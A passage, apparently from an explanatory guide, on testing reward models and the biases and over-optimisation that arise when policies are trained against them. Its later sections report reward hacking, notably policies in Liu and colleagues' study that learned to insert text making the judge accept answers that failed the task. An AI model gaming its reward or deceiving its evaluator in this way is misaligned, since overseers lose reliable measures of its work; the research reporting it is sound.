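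They trained the same policy with 17 reward models using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 9 that matched the policy's base model and prompts | 50–69% | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 that matched but were deliberately poor | 6–42% | 38.0–56.4 |
| 5 with a different base model or different prompts | 66–73% | 54.5–58.5 |

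Among matched reward models, the benchmark identified the bad ones, but above about 50% a higher score made no difference. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17 barely improved the policy. It was also the best at best-of-16 sampling, so it was a good reward model but unsuited to training the policy. The paper recommends applying the recipe of a leading reward model to one's own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished model.

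Researchers are still looking for a better predictor. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy is too coarse because it treats every error as harmful, although errors affect a policy's training in different ways. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do, but this is its developers' own finding on a narrower task. For now, public benchmarks are reasonable for ruling out bad reward models but poor for choosing among good ones.

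### A minimal test protocol

The invented team could test its reward model with about 700 human judgements.

1. **Set the test questions aside before training.** The team takes 400 real questions that users asked after it collected the training data, groups rewordings together, and checks for overlap with the training prompts. Each question gets one pair of answers, drawn from several language models, including the newest one the service might use.

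2. **Have new people label them.** Raters who didn't label the training data choose the better answer in each pair, and a second rater repeats 100 of the pairs to show how often people agree. At 75% accuracy, the margin is about 4 points overall and 8 or 9 points for a subject with 100 questions. The team also records the old judge's choices on the same pairs, so that it can see whether the student is better or worse than what it replaces, and checks the calibration of the student's probabilities.

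3. **Keep the old pool as a regression test.** The 20 examples answer different questions, so the reward model's raw scores for them aren't comparable. The editors therefore write a second, clearly better or worse answer to each question, which gives 20 fixed pairs. Every new version of the reward model has to rank them, and an editor reads any pair that changes from right to wrong.

4. **Try the scores in use.** For 200 further questions, the policy writes eight answers. The reward model picks one and the old judge picks another using the pool. The raters compare the two picks without knowing which is which, skipping questions where both methods chose the same answer. If they prefer the reward model's pick in 60% of 200 comparisons, the margin is about 7 points, so the improvement is probably real. If the team plans to train a policy on the scores, it also needs a short training run, since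 success at best-of-N doesn't guarantee success there.

5. **Open the main test once.** The team chooses checkpoints and settings on a separate validation set and writes down the accuracy it will accept beforehand. If the reward model fails and the team uses the failures to repair it, those questions become training material and the next version needs new ones.

The pool's 20 pairs are not a sufficient test on their own. Even if the reward model gets 90% of them right, the margin of error is about 13 points, and the pairs cover only school science and household technology. The team will also see them so often that it will unintentionally start choosing versions that do well on them. But the pairs stay the same from one version to the next, so they can reveal a sudden change that a fresh set of questions might hide.

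## Which dataset choices end up in the weights?

A held-out test can show that a reward model scores long answers higher, but not why. The raters may like long answers, their instructions may have asked for thoroughness, or the longer answer in most pairs may have come from a better language model. All three would affect the scores in the same way.

A dataset choice is any decision about examples, raters, instructions, pairing or aggregation that affects what a reward model learns. The choice of base model also affects this, though it isn't strictly a dataset choice. The table gives an example of each from the invented question-answering service.

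| Choice | Example | What the reward model can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Most questions are about school science | Habits that suit science, applied to tenancy law |
| Pairing | One answer in each pair comes from a stronger language model | That model's style as a sign of quality |
| Raters | Three editors of similar age and background | The tastes they share |
| Instructions | "Prefer thorough answers" | A bonus for length |
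| Disagreement | The majority's choice becomes the label | Nothing about the minority |
| Judge | One company's model labels all 20,000 pairs | The judge's opinions and habits |
| Base model | The team picks Llama over Gemma | Preferences from pretraining that the labels don't correct |

Training adjusts the same weights to fit all the labels at once, so the effects of these choices aren't stored separately. An editor who finds a bonus for length in the weights can't tell which row of the table it belongs to.

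### How a mild tendency becomes a rule

Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss on these pairs is lowest when the reward model scores the longer answer higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. This gap matches the raters' preferences because it corresponds to a 60% chance that the longer answer is chosen. But a developer who keeps the answer with the highest score ignores the size of the gap, so the longer answer wins all of these comparisons instead of 60% of them.

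Real answers are rarely equal in quality, so the bonus doesn't always decide which one scores higher. Suppose the difference in quality between a longer and a shorter answer follows a bell curve centred on zero. If its standard deviation is 1 on the reward model's scale, picking the higher-scoring answer selects the longer one 66% of the time. This rises to 79% with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 95% with 0.25. Raters would choose the longer answer only 58% to 60% of the time in all three cases. The bonus matters most when the candidates are close in quality, as drafts from a single policy often are.

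More labels won't remove the reward model's bonus for long answers, because raters share the bias behind it. Comparing answers with a fixed pool doesn't prevent the problem either. If the judge also favors length, long answers get higher win rates, and a developer who keeps the top answer will mostly keep long ones.

### Which examples, and in which pairs

The loss is a sum over pairs, so a subject with 15,000 pairs has fifteen times the influence of one with 1,000. If science is the larger subject and numbered steps improve most of its answers, the reward model may reward them everywhere, including in a reply to someone upset about losing a deposit. It could learn a different rule for each subject, but only if the smaller one has enough pairs to show that the rules differ.

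A dataset can also teach a reward model something its makers didn't intend. The Tech Trenches blog post *The Bias Lives in the Weights* describes a test of reward models on 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements about the same topics. Models trained on datasets about truthfulness scored the left-leaning statements higher, even after the researchers removed explicitly political and factually loaded pairs. The researchers didn't conclude that truthfulness itself was the cause. A developer is unlikely to check such a dataset for political bias, because its labels only mark statements as true or false.

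How answers are paired determines which differences the reward model can learn from the labels. If a strong language model writes one answer in every pair and a weak one writes the other, the strong model's headings and usual openings correlate with winning, and the reward model can learn to reward those instead of accuracy. Singh and colleagues avoided this by pairing answers from the same model.

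In Fein and colleagues' story comparisons, the longer story won 65% of the time before balancing, which corresponds to a reward bonus of 0.62 if nothing else differed. Balancing the wins between longer and shorter stories gives the reward model evidence that length doesn't matter. Pairing only stories of equal length would give it no evidence about length, so it might keep whatever preference it got from its base model.

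### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how strongly reward models and prompted judges favour five features common in machine-written answers:

- length, meaning extra words that add no information
- structure, such as a numbered list in place of prose
- jargon that the question doesn't call for
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
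- vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

These features occur together in ordinary answers, so the researchers built pairs that differed mainly in one of them. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions because any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. In one example, GPT-4o changed "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" to a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

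They made pairs for 100 questions per feature. The questions about length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion the answer could agree with. The vagueness questions were mostly research questions about language technology, where a vague answer is plainly worse. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

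The four reward models tested had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the corrected Skywork pairs. They went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of cases for both jargon and vagueness.

However, a strong preference isn't always a mistake. The models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time but disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked the lists too. They chose the longer version only 60.1% of the time, but disagreed with people more often on those pairs.

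Three prompted judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had a different weakness, choosing the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time. People chose it about 50% of the time, and the reward models were close to that. A team that used one of these judges to label its pairs would therefore risk training its student to prefer sycophantic answers, a preference that training on the Skywork pairs didn't produce.

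To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer had a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. If the answers were otherwise equal, these rates would correspond to reward bonuses of 0.64 and 0.18. Even the smaller bonus is enough to decide every pair in which nothing else differs, and the researchers designed their test pairs to be like that.

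They also correlated each feature with the choices on the test pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models, so on average people slightly disliked the features while the models favoured them.

For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlations in the training labels were close to those in people's new choices, so the labels explain little of the models' departure from human taste. The preference for vagueness may come from the base models, or from a trait that often accompanies vagueness, such as covering many aspects of a question. All four reward models were trained on the same data, so the study can't separate the effect of the data from other causes.

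The researchers then tried to correct the preferences by adding counterexamples. They found training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner. They mixed in ordinary Chatbot Arena examples to limit how much the new pairs changed the data, then trained the reward models further. The table shows how the models' disagreement with people changed.

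| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure | +4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |

Adding counterexamples reduced average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it backfired for structure and sycophancy. The reward models already favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often than people did. Every added pair reduced the models' preference for these features, whether or not that preference was too strong. A developer should therefore measure people's preference before adding counterexamples.

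In each added pair, the rejected answer was already the worse one before GPT-4o added jargon to it, so a reward model could often rank the pair correctly without learning anything about jargon. Pairing the winning answer with a jargon-filled copy of itself would isolate the effect of jargon better.

RewardBench scores stayed almost the same throughout. The benchmark therefore gave no sign of the biases, or of their partial removal.

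### Who rates, and under what instructions

Tech Trenches reports that about 40 contractors in the US and Southeast Asia supplied the preferences behind InstructGPT, and that three-quarters of them were under 35. They agreed 73% of the time. If they labeled equal shares, each person accounted for about 2.5% of the labels. In the invented service, each of the three editors would account for a third, and a habit shared by two of them would usually prevail.

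A rating can also depend on what the rater has in common with the writer. Herd (2026), in *Verdicts on Reddit’s Popular AITA Forum Shaped by…*, describes a University of Maryland analysis of 126,000 comments on a forum where people recount a conflict and ask whether they were to blame. Commenters who shared the poster's age or gender were more likely to clear the poster of blame, though shared age mattered less among older commenters.

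The study didn't involve reward models, but one trained on such verdicts, mostly from commenters in their twenties, would probably score posters in their twenties slightly more favorably. Each label would contain only a verdict, so the cause wouldn't be visible in the data unless someone had also recorded the commenters' ages.

Instructions change the labels even when the raters stay the same. When raters produced Bai and colleagues' older harmlessness labels, they may have preferred evasive answers because their instructions lacked one sentence. A reward model trained on those labels would learn the same preference, and no one could tell from the data that the sentence was missing.

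A prompted judge's verdict can also depend on the other instructions in the prompt. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had judges check answers against one rule at a time and then against a whole set of rules containing it. In one case, an answer encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep without suggesting that they consult a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the full set.

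When the judges were inconsistent, they were almost always too lenient, and the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. Prompting the judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but clarifying the rules and training the judges further did.

Checking 50 rules in one call is much cheaper than making 50 calls, but the labels will probably miss more violations, and a student trained on them will learn that answers with those violations are acceptable. Someone who later read the rule about regulated advice would reasonably assume that the labels enforced it. The team should at least store the full prompt with each label.

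### How to resolve disagreement

Raters often disagree for a reason the dataset doesn't record, such as their age or what they wanted the answer for. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. They prove that a reward model trained on such preferences ranks answers by their average chance of beating the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count.

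Suppose 60% of the raters are adults and 40% are children, and there are three answers to "Why does bread rise?" Answer A uses chemical terms, and answer B uses everyday words. Answer C also uses everyday words but digresses into the history of baking. Adults prefer A to B and B to C, while children prefer B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
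| A, technical | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B, plain | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C, plain but rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If the team collects the same number of votes on each pair and fits the Bradley-Terry model, B gets the highest of the three scores, about 0.3 above A's, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. The model then predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, while the true figure is 40%. Extra votes can't correct this, because no set of three scores can reproduce all the results.

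The winner also depends on whether the dataset contains C, which no rater ranks first. Without C, A beats B 60 to 40. Adding C, a rambling answer, would put B ahead of A even though neither of those answers had changed. Voting theorists have studied how someone could do this deliberately, which they call agenda manipulation. A developer is much more likely to do it by accident when choosing which models' answers to include.

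Now suppose the same raters judge the same answers, but the team takes a majority vote on each pair before training. The adults win every vote on which the two groups disagree, so the labels put A above B and C, and B above C. The reward model ranks A first, even though it is the children's last choice, and the labels no longer show that anyone disagreed.

B may well be the best single answer for a mixed audience, since adults rank it second and children rank it first. But the team should choose that compromise deliberately, and it can easily adopt one of these rules without realising it has made a choice.

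A single score can hide a minority even when the ranking is uncontroversial. If one answer beats another with 90% of the votes, the gap between their scores is the same whether the other 10% are careless clicks or come from readers who can't use the winning answer at all. Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by predicting a distribution of scores, as in the models described earlier.

### The judge that supplies the labels

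A judge model's verdicts depend on how its developer trained it. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had language models trained to have different characters score the same stories, and the judge's character shifted the scores. Judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family, so this preference doesn't explain most of the shift. A team that replaced its judge with one from another company would therefore still get labels influenced by the new judge's character.

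The loss affects how much of a shift in a judge's ratings a student learns. If one judge rates every story a point higher than another judge would, a student trained by regression learns the extra point, but a student trained on pairs doesn't. If a judge adds a point only to stories with happy endings, some pairs change winners, and both kinds of student learn to prefer happy endings.

Opinions can shift scores in this uneven way. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had language models rate how persuasive arguments were and found that the models confused agreement with quality. A bare assertion could score 6 or 7 out of 7 if the model had learned to believe it. The models often identified the weaknesses in such arguments but still scored them highly. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on a fictional character, it reproduced the bias, which is good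 evidence that training causes it.

People usually check a judge by reading its explanations, but these results suggest that this check can fail. An editor who read a sensible list of an argument's weaknesses might assume that the score reflected them. A scalar student learns only from the label, so it wouldn't even have the explanation.

### What the base model brings

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Six started from Meta's Llama 3 models and four from Google's Gemma 2.

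Their method builds on exhaustive token search, which Christian and other colleagues introduced in 2025. Because a language model's vocabulary is a finite list of tokens, a researcher can pose a question like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", have the reward model score every token as a complete answer, and sort the scores. This finds the best and worst one-token answers without sampling. In the 2025 work, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

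To measure the difference across all ten models, Christian and colleagues used psychologists' dictionaries of words about two kinds of value. Agency words concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words concern relationships ("love", "friends"). For this comparison they scored 263 of the dictionary words, because scoring every token on many prompts would have taken too much compute. They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

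On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. A model that simply ranked familiar words highly would do so on both kinds of prompt, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the reversal. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

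These preferences are relative, since the Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

The researchers also tested words for five moral values. On positive prompts, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. This evidence is weaker because only care showed a clear reversal on the negative prompts.

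The same split between agency and communion appears in the base models before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B give to each word as an answer, and found the split in both the pretrained versions and the versions trained to follow instructions.

They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. In theory, training a policy with a reward and a penalty for moving away from its starting point multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The calculation also works backwards. If a word has probability p under Gemma and q under Llama, then log q − log p is, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Very rare words can produce huge differences that never affect what either model writes, so the researchers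 weighted each difference by the word's average probability:

score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.4, the score is 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. If the probabilities are one in a trillion and one in a billion, the logarithms differ by 6.9, but the score is practically zero. For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

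### How much data it takes to remove the difference

Reward models from a leaderboard differ in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same comparison pairs, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and used it to score every token in the vocabulary.

With 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the word rankings of the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the next three. Communion words such as "families" rose in the Llama-based model, and agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma-based one. The rankings stabilised well before the end of training, but a gap remained. Runs on Unified Feedback, a separate dataset, showed that the amount of data mattered more than its source.

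| Reward models compared | Preference pairs | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely gone |
| Qwen against Llama or Gemma | 106,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, with a method that preserves the base model's abilities | More than 630,000 | Remained, and was large |

Qwen2.5 3B leaned even further towards communion than Gemma did, and its lean didn't shrink at all during training on the Skywork pairs. The figure of about 100,000 pairs therefore applies only to one pair of small base models and one kind of value.

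The method in the last row of the table keeps the base model's original output layer and its ability to generate text. In this it resembles Zhou and colleagues' language component and Le and colleagues' penalty. Such methods may preserve the base model's values along with its knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but Christian and colleagues didn't test it directly.

The choice of test questions can explain why these results seem to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that very different students trained on the same data agreed closely with one another. Huang and colleagues tested on pairs like the training pairs, where all the students had learned the same thing from the labels. Few preference pairs are about what the greatest thing in the world is, and where the labels contain little evidence, training is unlikely to change much of what the base model started with.

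One-word answers are an artificial test, though Christian's 2025 work found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones. The Llama and Gemma models here also date from 2024. These results don't show that a Llama-based reward model would rank two explanations of yeast by how much they mention freedom. The risk is greater for open-ended questions, such as whether to move away from family for a job, where both answers can be accurate and differ mainly in the values they express. The invented team's 20,000 pairs would be far too few to count on removing such a leaning.

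Reward models with similar benchmark scores can differ in their values, so a developer who picks a base model from a leaderboard is also picking values that the leaderboard doesn't measure.

### Don't pools and prompts contain choices too?

A fixed pool of rated examples also reflects the choices of the people who made it. The editors in the invented service decided which subjects to leave out, and the pool's agreed scores don't show who disagreed. Someone also chose the wording of the judge's prompt. A pool of 20 examples is more vulnerable to one person's taste than a dataset of 20,000 pairs from many raters.

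But a reader can inspect these choices, and even an outsider with no technical training could object to them. Publishing the 20,000 pairs wouldn't make the reward model's standard as easy to inspect, because a 0.18 bonus for jargon comes from a 54% majority that no one would notice by reading the pairs.

The pool's advantage in transparency is smaller once we include the judge. The judge's weights are opaque and reflect its developer's choices about raters, instructions and data. The invented team can't inspect those choices whether the judge scores answers directly or labels pairs for a student. The system is therefore already partly opaque before the team trains a student. Training one moves the human-readable part into weights and adds a second base model with its own leanings.

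The student, a small scalar model, is easier to examine in one respect, because it can score a whole vocabulary of single-token answers to a question. Llama and Gemma share 85,517 tokens, and the student needs only one short calculation for each. Comparing each token with a pool of 20 rated examples, in both orders, would take about 3.4 million judge calls.

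## What happens when another model is trained to raise the score?

A reward model that ranks most ordinary pairs correctly can still be a poor target for training, because keeping only the highest-scoring answers favours those the model overrates. Researchers call it over-optimisation when this selection continues to raise the score but quality levels off or falls.

### How selection finds the errors

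Best-of-N sampling shows the problem without any training. Suppose the quality of a policy's answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then has an average score of 2.5. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that score on average, and the answer's real quality averages only 1.25.

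Random errors like these make selecting by score less effective, but more samples still help. Now suppose one answer in 1,000 also exploits a flaw in the reward model. These answers have a quality of −3 but score higher than every ordinary answer.

| Answers drawn | Winner's quality, random errors only | Chance of drawing a flawed answer | Winner's quality, with flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
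| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 1.18 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | −1.05 |

A held-out test would probably miss this. The 400 test pairs in the invented service contain 800 answers, and there is a 45% chance that none of them is flawed. A single flawed answer would lower the measured accuracy by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-N because each step builds on the last. The policy can end up writing answers it would almost never have produced at the start.

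### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90% of the pairs to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

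They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new policy writes, this takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become, then averages the results. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these two curves fit the gold scores:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

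Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. α sets how fast R rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-N, R peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, R is 0.99 with 16 answers, peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 with 60,000, so the first 16 answers provide most of the maximum gain.

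The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers. They then tested it with up to 60,000 answers and its predictions held, which is better evidence than fitting a curve to results they had already seen.

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, mainly because β shrank as they grew. More data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Four times as much new data improved the gold score substantially, while repeating the same data four times made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

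We can't compare the two methods by KL divergence, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues instead plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

The gold model stands in for people, but the experiment is also an example of distillation, with the gold model as the teacher and the proxies as its students. The falling curves show that the teacher gives low scores to answers its student scores highly. They don't include errors in the gold model's predictions of what people want, so the real loss of quality could be larger.

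### What later work has changed

The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure and found that the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

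Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√min(log M, K)

This formula reflects two limits. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't gain much, even from a perfect reward. And M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so a policy can't be expected to do better than the best of those answers, and the best answer improves only slowly as M grows.

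The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. If it holds for the invented team, doubling its 20,000 pairs would raise the achievable gain by only about 3%, or 6% if one answer in 100 is relevant to a given prompt. The distance the team lets the policy move should also grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The theory assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing the answers' quality, so well-targeted labels could help more.

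### When extra samples help or hurt

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, derived how the best number of samples depends on the judge. In their mathematical model, every answer is a number drawn from a bell curve. The judge gives higher scores to answers closer to its target, which may differ from the correct value.

Suppose the answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the correct value is 1 and the judge's target is 2. With one sample, the average squared error is 2.0. If the developer keeps the answer closest to the judge's target, the error falls to 0.46 with 4 samples, because favoring answers near 2 moves the choice from 0 toward the correct value. The error then rises to 0.61 with 16 samples and 0.95 with 100, as the chosen answer moves past the correct value and approaches 2. If the judge's target were the correct value, the error would be about 0.001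 with 100 samples and would keep shrinking in proportion to 1/N², where N is the number of samples.

Extra samples therefore help as long as the judge's target is close enough to the truth. If it isn't, there is a best number of samples. A developer who doesn't know the truth can't calculate that number from the judge's scores.

The developer can also pick an answer at random, with better odds for higher scores. The model predicts that the best amount of randomness is larger when the judge is worse. Halder and Pehlevan found the same patterns when Llama 3 8B answered school maths problems and a weak judge chose among its answers. With a specialist maths reward model, more samples helped almost throughout. They describe the agreement as qualitative, so the formulas can't give a developer the right number of samples for a real system.

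### Asking the judge directly

A developer can avoid training a reward model by having the judge score every answer during reinforcement learning. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on summaries of Reddit posts. The judge was PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models, and the policy was the same size.

In the distilled version, the judge labelled pairs of summaries and a reward model learned from the labels. In the direct version, the judge rated each new summary from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. People then compared the resulting policies with the starting policy and with each other.

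| Comparison | Share of people's choices |
|---|---|
| Distilled reward against starting policy | 68% |
| Direct judging against starting policy | 74% |
| Direct judging against distilled reward | 60% |

Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. Distillation may lose some of the judge's knowledge, and a reward model trained on the starting policy's answers can become less accurate as the policy changes. The experiment doesn't separate these causes from a third possibility. The judge compared pairs in one version and rated single summaries in the other, and it may have been better at rating.

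This is still the most direct evidence here against the replacement, because both versions use the same judge and people evaluated the results. However, the judge, which was small enough to run at every step, agreed with human preferences only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2 model. A developer who can run a large judge only for labelling has to choose between distilling it and using a smaller judge directly. In separate comparisons with the starting policy, people preferred the policy trained with a distilled version of the large judge 71% of the time, close to the 74% for the policy trained with the small judge directly.

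### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a student that writes out its reasoning is safer to train another model against. The teacher, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. Some students learned to output only the score, much as a scalar reward model does. Others first imitated the teacher's written reasoning, then learned to match its scores through reinforcement learning.

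The researchers used the students to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and had the teacher score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The table's agreement figures (100 is a perfect match) measure how closely each student's scores matched the teacher's on ordinary answers.

| Student | Agreement with teacher | Teacher's score for the policy |
|---|---|---|
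| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, score only, with the teacher's written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the teacher | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the teacher | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A student's agreement with the teacher on ordinary answers didn't predict how policies trained to raise its score would turn out. The 14-billion-parameter student matched the teacher better than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning student did, but the teacher scored its policies far lower by the end of training. Larger score-only students delayed the decline in the teacher's scores but didn't prevent it. Shorter reasoning gave less protection, and a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning student was too small to stop the decline.

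When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the judge, which weakens the apparent advantage of reasoning students. The answers failed to do what the user had asked and included text designed to make the judge treat them as correct. One policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, did this consistently in more than 100 examples. The judge's instructions already included a warning about such answers, and several attempts to strengthen the instructions didn't help.

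In 2022, Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might stop holding once policies could manipulate a reward model. Here, the teacher's score no longer showed the failure, because the student had learned to score text so much like its teacher that both overrated the same text.

Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy directly on gpt-oss-120b's scores, so their study can't show whether direct judging would have been safer. Since the finished answers fooled gpt-oss-120b, a policy trained on its scores could probably have found the same weakness. Using the untrained 4-billion-parameter model directly as a judge produced little improvement by the teacher's standard. This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' result, because their direct judge was also the distilled model's teacher.

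Using reasoning judges in training also takes a lot of compute. The researchers gave as many machines to the judge as to the policy, and a full run took about 120 hours. When they had the judge compare answers instead of scoring them one at a time, training took about six times as long.

### Would a fixed pool resist better?

None of these experiments trains one policy against a fixed pool and another against a reward model distilled from the same judge, so any conclusion here is an inference. A pool has some advantages over a distilled reward model. Its judge is usually larger and hasn't been fitted to the starting policy's answers. The win rate also can't exceed 100%, so a policy that already beats every example gains nothing by exaggerating a feature further. The small scorer with a reference answer described earlier avoided rewarding very long answers, which is consistent with this.

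However, fixed examples don't prevent a policy from deceiving the judge. Liu and colleagues tested their Llama policy on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, behind only o3 among the models tested. A second version, trained with a judge that compared answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Neither version had trained against these baselines or with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The other two base policies didn't reach the same level, so the weakness is harder for some policies to exploit.

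Comparing an answer with twenty examples doesn't provide twenty independent checks, because text that makes the judge ignore the answer's content will probably work against every example. Saturation could make this worse, since once good answers beat nearly the whole pool, most of the remaining differences between scores may come from the judge's errors. A pool probably resists gradual drift better than a small reward model does, but there is little reason to expect it to resist text that deceives the judge.

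### Remedies during training

The usual precaution is to penalize the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping early, because the gold score at a given distance from the start was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with their 14-billion-parameter score-only student, and the policies still learned to exploit the student. The penalty can limit how far a policy moves, but the evidence doesn't show that it produces a better policy at the same distance.

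An ensemble of reward models can make the reward more cautious as well as measure uncertainty. If three reward models score an answer 5, 5 and 1, the developer can use the lowest score, so a bad answer gets a high reward only if all three overrate it. *PIRA* (2025) reports that earlier studies found ensembles give partial robustness. Biases shared by the models probably limit the protection.

Fresh labels on the current policy's answers address staleness, as in Stiennon and colleagues' repeated cycle of labelling and retraining. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain in gold score of:

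βd log k

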